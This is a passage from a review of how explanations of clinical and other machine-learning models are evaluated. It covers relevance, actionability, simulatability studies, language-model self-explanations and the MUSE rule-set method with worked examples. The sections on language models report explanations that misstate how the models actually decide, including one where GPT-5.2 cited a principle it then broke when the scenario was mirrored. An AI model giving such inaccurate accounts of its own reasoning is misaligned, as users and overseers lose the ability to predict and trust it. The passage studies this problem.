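The studies conflict more clearly on how much information to include. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 participants wanted only the few most important features, whereas Hou and Wang's participants tended to want more. Jia and colleagues give a reason to prefer less. They cite research in which radiologists used two to six cues to reach a decision and pathologists used one to four. They also cite research in which irrelevant information made experts' decisions worse.

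Clinicians also differ on whether to combine explanations. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) surveyed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, about a tool for maternal health risks. They preferred a combination of rules and SHAP in 30 of 42 responses. Eleven of the 14 preferred it in each of the two easier cases, but only 8 did in the complex, high-risk case, where they would probably most need an explanation. In the study by Brown and colleagues, only 18 of 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

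The user's job may account for some of the remaining variation. Physicians in that study rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so explanations can influence fewer of their decisions. They did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat "clinicians" as one audience.

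### Relevance and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts already believe. Clinicians often treat plausibility as a sign of quality. When Hou and Wang sorted their participants' comments, they defined the theme "explanation is accurate" as agreement with clinicians' expectations and thought processes. An explanation could be accurate in that sense and still describe the model badly.

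The explanations that respondents preferred in Hou and Wang's survey carry this risk. GPT-4 wrote them from the admission note and the predicted outcome, without access to the workings of the separate model that made the prediction. If that model had relied on an oddity in how one hospital writes its notes, GPT-4 could still have given sensible medical reasons for the same result. Hou and Wang also screened out obviously incorrect or irrelevant examples beforehand, so the survey does not show how often such reasons are wrong.

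Participants found the explanations based on attention weights the hardest to understand and the least reasonable. These were the only explanations taken from inside the predicting model. They highlighted words according to its attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each word influences the processing of the others, and participants complained about highlights on words such as "of" and "with". Attention weights may be a poor guide to what drives a prediction, or the model may have relied on such words. A developer would want to know which is true, but ratings of reasonableness cannot distinguish the two cases.

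An explanation can be highly relevant even when it is implausible. In the pneumonia model, the graph on which asthma lowered the risk of death contradicted what doctors believe, and this led the developers to discover a dangerous error. Explanations that only repeat what everyone on the ward knows can be useless, however plausible they are. Röber and colleagues add that simple explanations may encourage confirmation bias when they match the user's expectations, because nothing prompts the user to check further.

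### Acting on an explanation

Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed judging clinical explanations by their "potential actionability", meaning whether an explanation informs what the clinician does next. That could be a treatment, another blood test or a visit to the bedside. They give the example of age, which may be an important feature, but highlighting it does not help if the clinician would do the same for patients of any age.

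Actionability is narrower than relevance, because information can be relevant to users without giving them anything to act on. A doctor can act on learning that a prediction rests on a faulty blood-pressure reading, but an auditor who learns that a model works equally well for men and women may have nothing to change, even though she has the answer to her question.

An explanation can help a user make a decision even when the user can't change the feature it cites. Nobody can change a patient's age, but if two treatments carry different risks for older people, learning that age accounts for most of the score could affect the choice between them. A filter that removed every unchangeable feature would hide this information. The hospital team avoided this problem by applying its filter only to the list of suggested changes and keeping a separate chart of the reasons for the prediction.

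### Risk factors and causes

A feature can raise the predicted risk without being something to treat. In an example from the study by Brown and colleagues, the attribution chart showed that the concentration of oxygen the patient was inhaling strongly raised the predicted risk. The counterfactual showed that a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and a lower concentration of inhaled oxygen would together have moved the patient out of the highest-risk 5%.

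An explanation that says a patient's score would improve with less oxygen describes the model correctly. Staff give extra oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so a high value is a sign of serious illness. But following the explanation as advice would be dangerous, because turning down the oxygen could harm the patient while the score improved. A filter for unchangeable features would not catch the mistake, since staff can change the oxygen supply in seconds. To catch it, someone has to know what oxygen does to patients, which they cannot learn from the model.

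Murdoch and colleagues treat causal inference as a separate subject for this reason. It aims to show that changing one variable will change another, whereas interpretable machine learning usually describes relationships that need not be causal. An interpretation may suggest a cause for researchers to test in an experiment. The hospital team similarly took its advice on vaccines and smoking from outside guidelines and used the model only to identify the patients.

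Murdoch and colleagues use the Harvard admissions lawsuit to show how this affects relevance. Harvard's own researchers had fitted a logistic regression in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a weight of −0.418. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis to argue that the university used race unfairly. When Harvard's expert added other variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed, because such tests can at best establish an association. The dispute was about whether race had lowered applicants' chances. That is a causal question, so even a perfect reading of either model would not have settled it.

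### Measuring relevance

According to Murdoch and colleagues, the most convincing evidence comes from using an interpretation to solve the problem it was meant for. They cite a method that identified interactions between genes for biologists to follow up in experiments. Their second option is studies with human participants, but researchers often recruit online workers who have no stake in the problem. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked the knowledge for the task, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. Of the 274 healthcare papers they examined closely, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation.

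Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. *CHiRPE* asked clinical experts whether they could understand why the system had made its decision, and had them rate seven formats from 1 to 5 for interpretability. But a clinician could give a 5 to a clear explanation of something she does not need to know. To measure relevance, researchers would have to ask whether the explanation helped her make a particular decision, such as whether to admit or discharge a patient.

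Asking people which explanation they prefer makes them choose, but only among the options offered. Two of ten clinicians told Röber and colleagues that they already knew charts of feature importance and might favour them for that reason. The combined explanation in *Bridging the Trust Gap* had a different advantage, because it included both of its competitors. Participants could choose it in a survey without giving anything up, whereas on a ward they would have to spend time reading it.

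The explanations people say they prefer may not match the ones they give. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often justified a diagnosis by ruling out other diagnoses, yet experts gave such explanations low scores. Whether a designer included them would therefore depend on whether the designer only observed doctors or only collected ratings.

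Observing people during a task avoids some of these problems. Brown and colleagues counted how many features changed place in a participant's list after each explanation. The average was 0.81 for attribution charts, 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals. These changes suggest that the explanations affected how participants thought about the patient, but there was no correct list, so a change could have been for the worse. The comparison may also have favoured attribution charts, because participants had to name five important features and these charts ranked at least five, while the other explanations contained about four on average.

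### When users prefer what does not help them

People may like explanations that don't help them, which is an objection to all these measures except performance on a real problem. There is some evidence of this in the heart-failure interviews, where most of the German clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first, although about half the interviews revealed confusion about what its values meant.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) measured both preference and performance in a study of people working with an AI agent. Participants liked plain-language explanations best, but made more consecutive mistakes with them than with decision trees, which took longer to read. Preference was still some guide to performance, since language explanations led to better performance than feature-importance maps, which participants liked less, and did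 best on most measures overall.

Preference still matters, because clinicians will ignore a display they find tiresome. Researchers should therefore measure preference and usefulness separately and report both. To measure the usefulness of an explanation for a hospital alarm, they could ask clinicians what they would do next, both before and after seeing the explanation, and have independent experts judge whether any change was an improvement.

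Such a test would have to include false alarms, since clinicians also need help rejecting wrong recommendations. Brown and colleagues used five patients, all of whom the model rated as high-risk, and a clinical expert had confirmed that they would also seem high-risk to a clinician. So participants never had to decide whether an explanation gave them reason to overrule the model.

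## Simulatability, or predicting what the model will do

To know when to overrule a model, a clinician needs some idea of what it would do with patients other than the one on her screen. Simulatability is the criterion for whether she can predict this. Murdoch and colleagues require the user to be able to follow the model's whole decision process for any input, which they call a very strong constraint. Someone who can predict the output for typical patients but not for unusual ones does not meet their standard.

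### A stroke model with seven rules

Their example is a model that Letham and colleagues published in 2015 for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An algorithm used the records of 12,586 patients to learn a list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke within a year. The user starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits the patient.

| Rule | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
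|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% |
| 4 | Occlusion and stenosis of the carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

Suppose a 72-year-old man has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain, and his record mentions neither hemiplegia nor a cerebrovascular disorder. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply but rule 3 does, so the model's estimate is 23.8%, and the doctor can ignore the other four rules. She can work out just as quickly what would change the estimate. Without the attack, and with no other condition on the list, rule 7 would apply and the estimated risk would be 8.7%. If he were 65, the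 estimate would still be 23.8%, because rule 3 does not depend on age.

The list is easy to simulate, but its rules can mislead when read separately. Rule 6 gives a risk of 4.6% for people aged 70 or under, but only if they met none of the first five conditions. A doctor who read rule 6 alone would underestimate the model's figure for a 65-year-old with a transient ischaemic attack by a factor of five. A simulatable model may therefore need a separate test for modularity, although the nested levels of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest otherwise.

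To simulate CORONET's random forest, a doctor would have to follow the patient down more than a hundred trees and average the results. If each path contained eight tests, she would make over 800 comparisons for one patient, and she would have to start again to find out what a different albumin level would do. Each step is no harder than those in the stroke list, but there are far too many. A single tree can also be too large to simulate. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, find it hard to imagine that anyone would consider a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree with five. Murdoch and colleagues set no limit on size, and any limit would presumably depend on the user and how much time she has.

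### Three tasks that researchers can test

Since almost every black box fails the strict definition, experiments use weaker versions of it. They test whether people get the model's output right, whatever reasoning they use. Lage and colleagues distinguish three tasks, following a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

- In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. What risk does the stroke list give this 72-year-old?
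- In verification, a person sees an input and a proposed output, and checks whether they fit together. Would the list give him 8.7%?
- In counterfactual simulation, a person says whether the output would change if the input changed. What if he had not had the attack?

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) is a user study that compares explanations made of rules with explanations made of numerical weights. Its counterfactual task is more demanding, as participants have to find for themselves a change to a feature that would alter the prediction.

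The study also distinguishes between understanding the explanation and understanding the model. Suppose a surrogate for a credit model contains the rule that the lender refuses every loan above $10,000, but the credit model approves one for $12,000. A loan officer who predicted a refusal would understand the surrogate but be wrong about the model.

### The gain from an explanation

People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so their accuracy with one does not show how much it helped. Researchers therefore measure accuracy both with and without it and subtract:

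$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

Suppose a loan officer has to predict a credit model's decisions on 20 applications. She gets 12 right (60%) without explanations and 15 right (75%) with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 75% would overstate how much the explanations helped, because she was already right 60% of the time without them.

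A high starting accuracy leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The loan officer's normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. A colleague who improved from 90% to 95% would gain only 5 percentage points but have a normalised gain of 0.5, because the explanations halved his errors. A negative value means the explanations misled people. The measure is unreliable when starting accuracy is close to 100%, because one or two answers can then change it greatly.

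An explanation that contains the answer can also produce a large gain without teaching the reader anything. In the earlier SHAP example, the chart for a patient with low oxygen and diabetes had bars of 20 and 10, above a baseline of 0. A reader asked to predict this patient's score could add the bars and get 30. If then asked for the score with normal oxygen, the same reader would probably say 10, but the model gives 0.

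Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies in which people had to predict the model's outputs for the same cases that the explanations covered. They avoided this in their own forward tests by explaining one set of cases and asking about another. In their counterfactual tests, they explained the original case and asked about an altered version of it.

Participants can also predict a model's output without understanding the model if they know the right answer. If a credit model is correct for 85% of borrowers, an experienced loan officer may often match its predictions by judging the borrowers well. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was right as often as it was wrong, for both positive and negative results. A participant who always gave the true answer would have matched the model only half the time.

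### Anchors and the option not to answer

Two years earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, had tested a type of explanation that makes clear where it applies. An anchor is an if-then rule that almost guarantees a prediction, whatever the values of the other features. For one model of online loans, a credit score of 649 or less was an anchor for the prediction "bad loan". A rule *A* is an anchor for a case *x* if it applies to *x* and

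$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr] \geq \tau$$

Here *f* is the model, and *z* is a randomly altered version of the case that still satisfies the rule. The left-hand side is the proportion of such versions for which the prediction stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95.

They compared anchors with LIME, their own earlier method, which fits a weighted sum of features to the model's behaviour near one case. A LIME explanation doesn't show how near another case has to be for the weights to apply. For example, LIME may give "not" a positive weight in a film review containing "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to "not good" would misjudge how the word affects the model's output.

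The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For models of income and of rearrest after prison, they first looked at ten predictions without explanations and predicted the output for ten new cases. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The results for the income model are below, and the share correct among all cases is calculated from the two columns before it.

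| Explanations seen | Cases answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | about 44% | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | about 61% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | about 43% | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | about 71% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | about 54% | 10.5 |

With one anchor, participants made no mistakes, but they declined to answer more than half the time. Over all cases, they predicted no more outputs correctly than they had without an explanation, whereas participants given LIME explanations predicted more. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize accuracy among the cases answered because, they argue, people hardly understand a model if they are often confident and wrong. This emphasis is reasonable for a doctor, who may lose less by admitting that she cannot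 predict the tool than by guessing. But it does not satisfy the strict definition, which requires an answer for any input.

On the rearrest data, seeing a second LIME explanation lowered participants' accuracy among the cases they answered from 98.1% to 72.9%. They may have found two sets of weights hard to combine, since many commented that anchors were easier to apply, especially when they had several explanations.

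Anchors also become long when the model is close to changing its prediction. For one man whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions, including his race, occupation and marital status. Very few other people would meet all nine, so learning the anchor would hardly help anyone predict the model's other outputs.

### Longer explanations and new concepts

Lage and colleagues studied what makes a set of rules slow to use. They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. The researchers invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants saw the system's rules and some observations about an alien, and then performed one of the three tasks. Only 367 of the 900 met the conditions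 for inclusion, mainly by passing practice questions.

In the experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. An extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and an extra concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several rules had no statistically significant effect.

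People were faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when it used a named concept that the explanation had defined for that combination. The difference was about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for meals. This is some evidence against the idea that grouping information makes it easier to use. But the names were new to the participants, so the result may not apply to groups of features that a specialist already recognizes.

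None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so harder explanations slowed them down rather than making them less accurate. The type of task did affect accuracy, which was lower for counterfactual questions than for forward simulation. A design that works well when people predict outputs may therefore work less well when they have to identify what would change an output.

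The experiments measured how easily people can apply rules that describe the system completely, as a doctor does when using the stroke list. They did not test whether an explanation of a black box helps people predict it. Using a model of house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found in 2017 that people simulate black boxes and longer explanations less accurately.

### Five types of explanation compared

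Hase and Bansal's study, which had the safeguards described above, did use black boxes. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses. In one task, they predicted whether a model would classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In the other, they predicted whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

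Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested prototypes, which show a similar known case, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of changes that would reverse the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on new cases. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not do well by helping with only a few cases.

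The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
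| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on tabular data and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, about one such result would be expected by chance. The prototype method is also itself a model, so participants who saw prototypes were predicting a different black box from the other participants. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the study may have been too small to detect real effects of some methods.

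Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. But participants also saw the material a second time, and no group reviewed it without explanations, so practice may have contributed. If it did, the gains from the explanations were even smaller.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one example, a model had classified a sentence as positive, and the explanation was an anchor, a word whose presence is enough to keep the prediction the same. The anchor was "bittersweet", but the altered sentence replaced it with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and gave participants no information about the new prediction. They needed to know what would make the prediction change.

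Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would answer correctly. On the text data, a rating increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy.

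### Explanations in a model's own words

A large language model can write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation usually reads well, but people need to know whether it helps them predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

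Chen and colleagues found a real case of this. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork is not commonly eaten there. This explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when the researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 said no.

To measure such failures, they had language models write related questions for each explanation. Human readers then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. The researchers discarded questions for which it did not, and calculated the precision of the explanation on the rest:

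$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o_{x'}\bigr]$$

*C*\* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*′) is the answer the reader infers, and *o*<sub>*x*′</sub> is the answer the model gives. If readers can infer answers to six of ten questions, and the model gives the inferred answer to five of them, precision is 83%.

A very narrow explanation could score well on precision, so there is a second measure, generality:

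$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}}\alpha(x',x'')$$

The function α measures how similar two questions are. An explanation about all birds has higher generality than one about eagles, because it helps with more varied questions.

On yes/no questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Step-by-step explanations that the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than justifications they wrote afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to generality, meaning how many questions an explanation covered.

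The plausibility of explanations was almost uncorrelated with their precision (about 0.02), although different people's ratings of plausibility correlated with one another at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

The method needs some changes when a model writes longer text. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony. But the reader cannot predict the exact words, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out. Chen and colleagues had suggested asking people to pick out the model's real output from among fakes.

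### Small gains for people

Chen and colleagues did not test how well people could predict the models without explanations, so the precision they measured does not show how much the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison with 28 volunteers and explanations by GPT-4, already an old model by then. The volunteers saw a question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. They were told to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own.

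Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. For a doctor, this might be worse than no explanation, since she would feel surer of her predictions without making noticeably better ones.

The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question added facts, but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. When a new question reversed an assumption in the original, participants did worse than chance both before and after seeing the explanation. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

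The volunteers' written comments suggest why the gains were uneven. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

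### Tests on newer language models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using records on subjects such as heart disease, breast cancer and income. In the heart disease task, a model read a description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had the disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for another patient from the same dataset, who differed in one or two features. Using real patients avoided combinations of features that make no medical sense.

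Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

Some explanations instead misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with roughly 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

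Questions with planned alterations may not reflect the odd behaviour people encounter in ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. Experiments like this show which changes to a prompt affect the model's behaviour, so their results can be used to check answers to counterfactual questions.

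Karvonen and colleagues then tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity. They asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its judgements. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, outputs stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did matter. Even an accurate list of what a model is processing does not let the reader predict what would happen if part of it were different.

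The researchers also trained models to write better explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The stronger models presumably predicted well enough from the transcript alone that a bad explanation could only lower their accuracy.

The two studies differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, and took this as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Both findings could be correct, because the first study tested written explanations and the second tested yes/no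 predictions after training.

### Can a model replace the human predictor?

Mayne et al. and Karvonen et al. used only language models as predictors. Using models makes it possible to test thousands of cases, but simulatability is supposed to concern the intended user. Whether the results apply to people depends on whether models and people draw the same conclusions from an explanation.

Chen and colleagues found some support for this. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.486 against 0.504). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, it agreed with them slightly more than they did with one another (0.296 against 0.265). But the people did not agree much with one another, so matching their level of agreement is a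 low standard.

Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. Their model judge gave the same yes/no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15, but people's by 2. The judges' averages cover explanations by three models, while people saw only GPT-4's, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

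Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues asked whether an explanation logically implied an answer, which leaves less room for different guesses. Hong and Roth's participants had to predict what the model would say even when the explanation did not settle it, as a doctor using a hospital tool usually has to.

A stand-in could be useful if it ranked explanations in the same order as people do, even if its individual answers differed from theirs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithmic agents to perform the user's task, with this more modest goal. It compared the agents with people in several user studies, including Hase and Bansal's, to see whether an explanation that helped people also helped the agents.

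But even a ranking can depend on the predictor, since some explanations helped weak models and misled strong ones. Developers could use language models to find explanations that mislead every predictor, as Mayne and colleagues did, and correct or discard them before testing clinicians. They would still have to test clinicians to find out whether clinicians can predict what a hospital tool will do from the remaining explanations.

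## Unambiguity, or one reason for each case

A clinician may be unable to predict a model's output because its explanation gives her two answers. Suppose one rule assigns a high risk to patients with low albumin, and another assigns a low risk to younger patients with good oxygen levels. She cannot tell from these rules what the model does with a younger patient with low albumin and good oxygen levels. To prevent such conflicts, Lakkaraju and colleagues made unambiguity one of the aims of MUSE. Markus and colleagues call a similar criterion in medicine "clarity".

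### How MUSE chooses its rules

MUSE needs a dataset and the black box's label for each case, but no access to the black box's inner workings. A standard algorithm first lists combinations of conditions, such as "female and aged 50 or over", that hold for at least 1% of the cases. MUSE then builds a small set of rules from this list.

Each rule is a triple (*q*, *s*, *c*) of an outer condition, an inner condition and a label. In the rule "For patients under 60, if oxygen is 95 or over, the risk is low", *q* is the age condition, *s* is the oxygen condition and *c* is "low".

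The rules have no order, so a patient may meet one, several or none of them. If she meets exactly one, she gets its label. If she meets several, a tie-breaking function chooses the rule that agrees most often with the black box. If she meets none, she gets a default label without a reason. The default is the black box's most common label among the training cases that no rule covers.

For a set *R* of *M* rules, a dataset *D* and a black box *B*, three formulas measure unambiguity and fidelity:

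$$\text{ruleoverlap}(R)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{overlap}(q_i\wedge s_i,\;q_j\wedge s_j)$$

$$\text{cover}(R)=\bigl|\{x\in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i\wedge s_i \text{ for some } i\}\bigr|$$

$$\text{disagreement}(R)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\{x\in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i\wedge s_i,\; B(x)\neq c_i\}\bigr|$$

The overlap of two rules is the number of cases that meet both. Cover is the number of cases that meet at least one rule, and disagreement counts the cases in which a rule's label differs from the black box's. MUSE looks for the set of rules that maximises

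$$\lambda_1[P_{\max}-\text{numpreds}]+\lambda_2[O_{\max}-\text{featureoverlap}]+\lambda_3[O'_{\max}-\text{ruleoverlap}]+\lambda_4\,\text{cover}+\lambda_5[F_{\max}-\text{disagreement}]$$

Here numpreds is the total number of conditions, and featureoverlap counts features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition. The λs are weights, and the maxima are upper bounds that turn each penalty into a nonnegative reward. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules, five groups and seven conditions in any one *q* or *s*. The sum must include cover because an explanation with no rules would have no overlaps and no errors.

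Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is always fast. MUSE starts with the best single rule, then removes or exchanges rules as long as the total improves enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result scores at least about a fifth of the best possible total. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the upper bounds are so large that, with similar weights, even an empty set of rules would get most of the possible score.

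When a user names features of interest, MUSE takes the outer conditions only from those features, and the featureoverlap term discourages it from reusing them in the inner conditions.

### A worked example

Consider an invented explanation with three rules. Two of them have a single condition, to keep the example short.

1. If age is 60 or over, the risk is high.
2. If albumin is below 30, the risk is high.
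3. If age is under 60 and oxygen is 95 or over, the risk is low.

| Patient | Age | Albumin | Oxygen | Black-box label | Rules met | Label from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 90 | High | 1 and 2 | High |
| B | 65 | 40 | 97 | Low | 1 | High |
| C | 45 | 40 | 98 | Low | 3 | Low |
| D | 50 | 28 | 96 | High | 2 and 3 | High, after a tie-break |
| E | 40 | 38 | 91 | Low | None | Low, by default |

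Cover is 4 out of 5 because E meets no rule. A and D each meet two rules. This is harmless for A, whose two rules give the same label, but D's two rules give different labels. Rule 2 takes priority in the tie-break because it matches the black box on both patients it covers, A and D, while rule 3 matches it on C but not on D. The default label is low because the black box gives that label to E, the only uncovered patient.

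The text of the MUSE paper and its table of formulas give different counts for this example. The text describes rule overlap as the number of reasons beyond one for each case, so A and D add one each, for a total of 2. The formula counts every ordered pair of rules, so A contributes (1, 2) and (2, 1), D contributes (2, 3) and (3, 2), and the total is 4. The text of the 2017 version, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, describes overlap in pairs, as the formula does.

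The choice of count can change which explanation seems less ambiguous. A patient who meets *k* rules adds *k* − 1 under the text's definition and *k*(*k* − 1) under the formula. One patient who meets four rules therefore adds 3 or 12, while four patients who each meet two rules add 4 or 8 in total. An explanation with the one four-rule patient is thus less ambiguous than an explanation with the four two-rule patients under the text's definition, but more ambiguous under the formula.

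Disagreement has the same problem. In the text, disagreement is the number of patients whose final label is wrong, which is 1 because only B is mislabeled. The formula adds up the errors of each rule, which gives 2 because it also includes rule 3's error on D, which the tie-break corrects. Counting by rule is mathematically useful because each rule adds a fixed number of errors, whatever the other rules are, and the proof of the guarantee uses this fact.

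### How MUSE performed

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of about 86,000 defendants, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people with or without a diagnosis of depression. They compared it with two earlier methods, using each to approximate a neural network. One produces decision sets, which are unordered rules on a single level, and the other produces decision lists, such as the seven-rule stroke model.

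On the depression data, MUSE's rule overlap was 1% to 2% and its cover was 95% to 98%. Ordinary decision sets did equally well. These results partly reflect the tuning, which required at least 95% cover and allowed at most 5% of cases to meet several rules. They show that the method can reach its targets on these data. But even with 98% cover, about 660 of the 33,000 people would get only the default label.

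MUSE improved on decision sets by using shorter rules for the same fidelity. With an average of ten conditions per rule, its labels matched the network's for about 80% of people, while the other methods needed at least twenty conditions to do as well. To test customisation, the researchers chose features of interest at random 100 times. For the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than an adapted version of decision sets and 38% fewer than an adapted version of decision lists.

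In the main user study, 33 people each saw one type of explanation of the depression model and answered five questions. One question was whether they could be absolutely sure that a 65-year-old woman was "healthy" and, if not, what other conditions would have to hold. Another 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE explanations customised to each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
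|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78.3 seconds |

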